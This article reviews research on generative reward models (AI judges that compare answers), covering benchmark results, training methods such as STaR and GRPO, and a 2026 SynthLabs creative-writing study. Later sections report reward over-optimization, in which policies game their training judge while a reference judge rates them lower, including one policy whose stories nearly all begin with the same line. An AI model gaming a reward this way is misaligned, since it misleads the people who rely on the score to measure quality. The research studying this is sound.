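|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself (Llama 3.1 8B) | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
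| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.1 | 68.8 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | 69.6 | 75.6 | 78.3 |

A separate judge that learned only from GPT-4's reasoning scored 70.5%. On held-out UltraFeedback data, the judge that started with GPT-4's rationales rose from 62.9% to 71.7%. This was the best result for any STaR-SFT judge, but it was below STaR-DPO. The judge that started with the 70B model reached 69.6% in the last round, and the one that started with its own rationales reached 67.4%.

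Mahan and colleagues hypothesize that outside rationales are "off-policy", meaning that the judge would be unlikely to write them itself. The judge could learn to imitate them on familiar comparisons, but on new ones it would produce reasoning unlike anything it trained on, and its verdicts would become less accurate. They did not test this hypothesis.

The GPT-4 results fit the hypothesis well. The score dropped when the judge imitated GPT-4 and recovered once it returned to its own reasoning. The Llama 70B results are evidence against the hypothesis. The judge did fine in the round that used outside rationales, then lost almost 14 points in the two rounds that used its own. The paper understates this drop by calling it "somewhat worse generalization".

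A higher learning rate may be a simpler explanation for the decline under post-rationalization. The appendix lists a rate of 0.00002 for that method and 0.000001 for STaR-SFT and STaR-DPO, so each training step could change the model up to about twenty times as much. Large updates on a narrow dataset can damage a model's other abilities, wherever the rationales come from. A run with equal learning rates would have helped to separate the two explanations.

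After the last round on UltraInteract, the post-rationalized judge scored 58.2% on RewardBench, both with one sample and with a vote over 32. Its samples probably almost always agreed, even when the verdict was wrong.

### From test scores to better chatbots

All these results come from one base model with 8 billion parameters. Larger models judge better without training, so they may have less to gain from it, but they may also write better rationales to learn from. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

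More importantly, Mahan and colleagues never used their judges to train a policy, and later work gives some reason not to rely on accuracy alone. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the best reward model for RLHF depends on the policy. Results could get much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark.

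RewardBench has also become easier for current models. Malik and colleagues built its successor mostly from new human-written prompts and added tests covering factual accuracy, precise instructions and questions with several equally good answers. On average, models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark. Part of that drop comes from the format, because most questions require picking the one correct answer out of four, where guessing gives 25%. A model that wins 82% of its pairwise comparisons would beat three wrong answers only 55% of the time if its errors were independent. In mid-2025 the highest score was 77.2%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge without special training for the task.

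## How was the paper received, and what have later tests found?

Later papers, including one from SynthLabs in October 2026, still list *Generative Reward Models* as a preprint. Researchers mostly cite it for its general idea, often together with *Generative Verifiers*, a DeepMind paper from two months earlier. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites both for the claims that reasoning judges cope better with unfamiliar data and that voting improves them. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites *Generative Reward Models* as a reference for this type of model in general.

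The training method seems to have had less influence. Hong and colleagues call two of their baselines CoT-GenRM, but trained them on rationales from people or a larger model. The main idea behind STaR-SFT and STaR-DPO was that a model learns from its own reasoning, and neither baseline did this.

### Do generative judges handle unfamiliar data better?

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern as Mahan and colleagues with different training data. They trained a score-based model and a generative one, both starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on a preference collection called Unified-Feedback. Like GenRM, their generative model outputs a letter without reasoning. The score-based model was ahead on held-out Unified-Feedback comparisons, 69.3% to 66.8%, but the generative model led on RewardBench, 80.0% to 74.1%. The RewardBench lead is a relative gain of 8%, close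 to the 10% that Mahan and colleagues reported for a judge that reasons and votes, trained on UltraFeedback.

A score-based model can close part of this gap. Adding a text-generation loss to the scoring loss raised one such model's score to 77.4% on RewardBench. The full GRAM method improves the generative model instead. It first trains the model to write two answers to each prompt, which requires no preference labels, and then trains it to pick the better one. This model scored 85.1%.

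The loss function probably doesn't explain the generative model's lead. Let Z_A and Z_B be the raw outputs (logits) that the language model computes for the letters "A" and "B". If A is the better answer and only these two letters count, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(Z_A − Z_B)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with a difference between logits in place of a difference between scores. But unlike a score-based model, the generative model reads both answers together and uses the language model's existing output layer instead of a new one.

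*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing the output layer alone. Its generative model, which does not use reasoning, follows the design of the DeepMind verifier and so scores one answer at a time. The researchers built this model and an ordinary scoring-layer model on each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training used either 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons or 1,000 math comparisons from the RewardMATH dataset. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

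| Training data | Test data | Scoring layer | Generative, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased | 68.7 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, in French | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench math | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 78.6 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1 | 97.9 |
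| RewardMATH | RewardBench math | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 54.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 64.5 |

After training on UltraFeedback, neither type of model did consistently better. After training on math, the generative models scored 4 to 7 points higher on chat and code, although on chat they were barely above chance. The existing output layer may therefore help when training data is very narrow. It doesn't seem to explain all of the lead that Wang, Gan and colleagues found, so reading the answers side by side may matter too.

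Scoring-layer models got 98.8% of RewardBench's math comparisons right after training on RewardMATH, but only about half after training on UltraFeedback, so a scoring layer can learn to judge this kind of math. In 2024, the Bradley-Terry model scored below chance on RewardBench's Reasoning category after training on math, code and logic. Its training data seems a likelier cause of that result than its scoring layer.

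Score-based models have since improved a great deal with more data. Wu and colleagues trained a hybrid judge on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B that outputs a letter immediately and reasons only when its confidence is low. It averages 84.3% over RewardBench, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, compared with 83.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2, a score-based model also built on Qwen3 8B. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores higher on RewardBench, 93.7% to 92.0%, but lower on RM-Bench, which includes subtle errors and misleading style, 82.6% to 87.9%.

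The Skywork model was trained on 20 million annotations, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000 comparisons. Reasoning may therefore partly substitute for data, but it is much slower. Their 8B judge took about 27 seconds per comparison with a full chain of thought, against 0.12 seconds when it answered with only a letter. On the 700 JudgeBench comparisons, reasoning corrected 180 of the quick answer's verdicts but spoiled 127 that had been right.

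### From short rationales to reinforcement learning

Hong and colleagues argue that earlier generative judges reason too briefly. A judge that writes a rationale of a few hundred tokens can easily miss one false statement in a fluent answer, and a vote among many short rationales may not help if the judge misses it every time.

As a remedy, Hong and colleagues first had QwQ-32B, a larger model built for long reasoning, write ten chains of thought for each comparison. They kept the longest one that reached the correct verdict and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to imitate it. They then switched to reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

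For each comparison, GRPO has the judge write a group of rationales, in this case eight. Each rationale gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight verdicts are right, each correct rationale gets +0.54 and each wrong one gets −1.62, and training makes the correct rationales more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Unlike STaR-DPO, which collects its rationales once per round, GRPO keeps sampling new ones as the judge changes.

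The resulting judge, Think-RM, scored 86.4% on RewardBench with a single chain of thought. The CoT-GenRM baseline trained on QwQ's shorter rationales scored 78.3%, or 79.3% with 16 votes. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same comparisons scored 78.1%.

Most of Think-RM's gain on RewardBench came from imitation, which alone brought accuracy to 85.4%. Reinforcement learning mainly raised accuracy on familiar data, from 74.9% to 81.5%, and cut the average length on RewardBench from about 2,270 tokens to 1,420. Mahan and colleagues hypothesized that judges generalize poorly when they learn from another model's reasoning. Think-RM is evidence against this, because it learned that way and gained over 14 points on unfamiliar data before any reinforcement learning. Perhaps long chains of reasoning that include reconsideration of earlier steps transfer better than short explanations.

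Raychev and colleagues tested STaR directly against GRPO. They trained Qwen3 4B to choose the better of two short stories and measured how often it matched the labels:

| Training of the 4B reasoning judge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0 |
| STaR | 60.7 |
| Imitating the reasoning of Qwen3 32B | 64.7 |
| GRPO | 83.2 |

They do not specify which variant of STaR they used. The tiny gain looks more like the 2024 UltraFeedback result for STaR-SFT than the one for STaR-DPO. Even so, GRPO leads by so much that it would be the natural first choice today.

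Raychev and colleagues also tried to reduce position bias by adding a bonus when the majority verdict was right in both orders. The bonus had essentially no effect, because it doubled every correct reward in a group and GRPO's division by the standard deviation canceled the doubling.

### Does a better judge train a better policy?

Hong and colleagues then trained policies with their judges and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with reference answers. After a correction for answer length, the policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model won 27.5% of comparisons. The policies trained with the two CoT-GenRM baselines won 31.9% and 31.7%, and the one trained with Think-RM won 31.6%. Think-RM's large lead on RewardBench therefore did not produce a better policy by this measure. The Think-RM policy had a higher win rate before the correction, 47.2% against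 40 to 41%, but it also wrote longer answers.

The generative judges beat the Bradley-Terry model by about 4 points, but Hong and colleagues also changed the reward scheme. The generative judges compared the policy's answers with one another, while the Bradley-Terry model scored each answer separately.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, show how much the reward scheme matters. They trained score-based and generative reward models on the same 40,500 comparisons, and the generative ones were clearly better at picking the better answer. They then used both kinds in reinforcement learning, where the generative model's reward was the probability it gave to the verdict that the policy's answer beat a reference answer. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the advantage almost disappeared. The policy trained with the generative model scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 30.5% for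 the policy trained with the score-based model. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the scores were 35.8% and 33.2%, but the generative model's policy was slightly worse on three of the four other tests.

One likely reason is that a judge model's reasoning usually determines the winner before the model outputs its final letter. The probability of that letter is then close to 0 or 1, so it carries little information about how much better the chosen answer is.

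Wang, Zhu and colleagues replaced the probability with a count of wins. The judge compares each new answer with several fixed "anchor" answers, and the reward is proportional to the number it beats. For a policy that reasons before it answers, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8% to 39.4%, and taking eight votes per comparison raised it to 41.3%. For a policy that answers directly, the gain was smaller, from 32.3% to 35.2%, and voting did not add to it.

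In another version, the judge compares the policy's answers with one another. If the verdicts form a cycle, the method tries to drop the preferences with the least support. That version reached 40.0% with voting.

This experiment doesn't directly test the reward that Mahan and colleagues proposed. For a reasoning judge, their formula would use the share of many sampled rationales that vote for a response, which reduces the collapse toward 0 or 1. The main comparison also doesn't include a score-based model whose scores are converted to ranks, so part of the gain may not come from using generative judges.

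### The 2026 study from SynthLabs

Raychev, Nathan Lile and Rafael Rafailov ran a much broader set of policy-training experiments. Lile and Rafailov had also co-written the 2024 paper. The team chose creative writing because no program can check whether a story is good, and used Qwen3 models throughout.

They started with LitBench, a collection of Reddit story pairs in which both stories answer the same prompt and the one with more votes counts as better. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 of these pairs. This judge, which outputs a letter without reasoning, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to label about 21,800 further pairs, then trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. Some were direct judges, trained by supervised fine-tuning to output a letter, and the others were reasoning judges, trained with GRPO.

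Each small judge then supplied the preferences for training a policy with online DPO. The policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the training code discarded the pair if the two verdicts conflicted. Reasoning judges wrote one rationale per order, without voting.

Every ten steps, the policy generated stories for a fixed set of prompts. Raychev and colleagues had the small judge and the reference judge compare these stories, and calculated separate Elo ratings from each judge's verdicts. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning a comparison.

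At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than direct judges did on the fixed set of human stories. In policy training the order usually reversed. Direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings:

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the direct judge's policy (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
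| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. "Seven of eight" slightly overstates the result, since the interval includes zero in three settings. Each setting had only one training run per judge type, so the intervals leave out variation between runs and are too narrow.

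Part of the difference comes from over-optimization, in which the policy learns to score higher with the judge used to train it while its rating from the reference judge falls. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's rating from the 4B judge rose from 1,808 at step 320 to 1,972 at step 460, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. Across the eight settings, policies trained by reasoning judges ended 130 points below their peak on average, compared with 60 points for those trained by direct judges. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4B policy at around step 320, so larger policies may over-optimize sooner.

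More training can also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. A reasoning judge trained for 250 GRPO steps reached 79.2% accuracy and produced a better policy than one trained for 300 steps, which reached 82.3%.

Direct judges can be over-optimized. Wang, Gan and colleagues had reward models pick the best of up to 244 answers and scored the picks with a separate "oracle" reward model. For their baselines, both score-based and generative, the oracle's score began to fall at roughly 54 answers. Their own model, GRAM, mostly avoided the decline. In the SynthLabs study, a direct judge still performed well when a lower DPO β gave the policy more freedom to change. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak reference rating from under 400 to over 1,100.

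The reversal is hard to attribute to reasoning itself, because the direct and reasoning judges also differed in training method. Raychev and colleagues did not train a direct judge with GRPO, and such a judge might have shown the same decline.

The choice of reference judge may matter even more. It is a direct judge from the same model family, and all the small judges learned from its labels. If direct judges share tendencies that appear only on unusual text, the reference judge would reward policies for matching those tendencies. One reason to suspect this is that, in the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line.

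As a check, Raychev and colleagues had a much larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compare stories from the best policies in two settings. It chose the direct judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42 to 63%). They rightly call this inconclusive about which policy is better, but the lead is much smaller than the original ratings imply. Those ratings had Elo gaps of 135 and 269 points, which correspond to about 27 and 33 wins out of 40, while the larger model's comparisons produced 17 and 25. Much of the direct judges' advantage therefore seems to depend on the choice of judge, and no people rated the stories.
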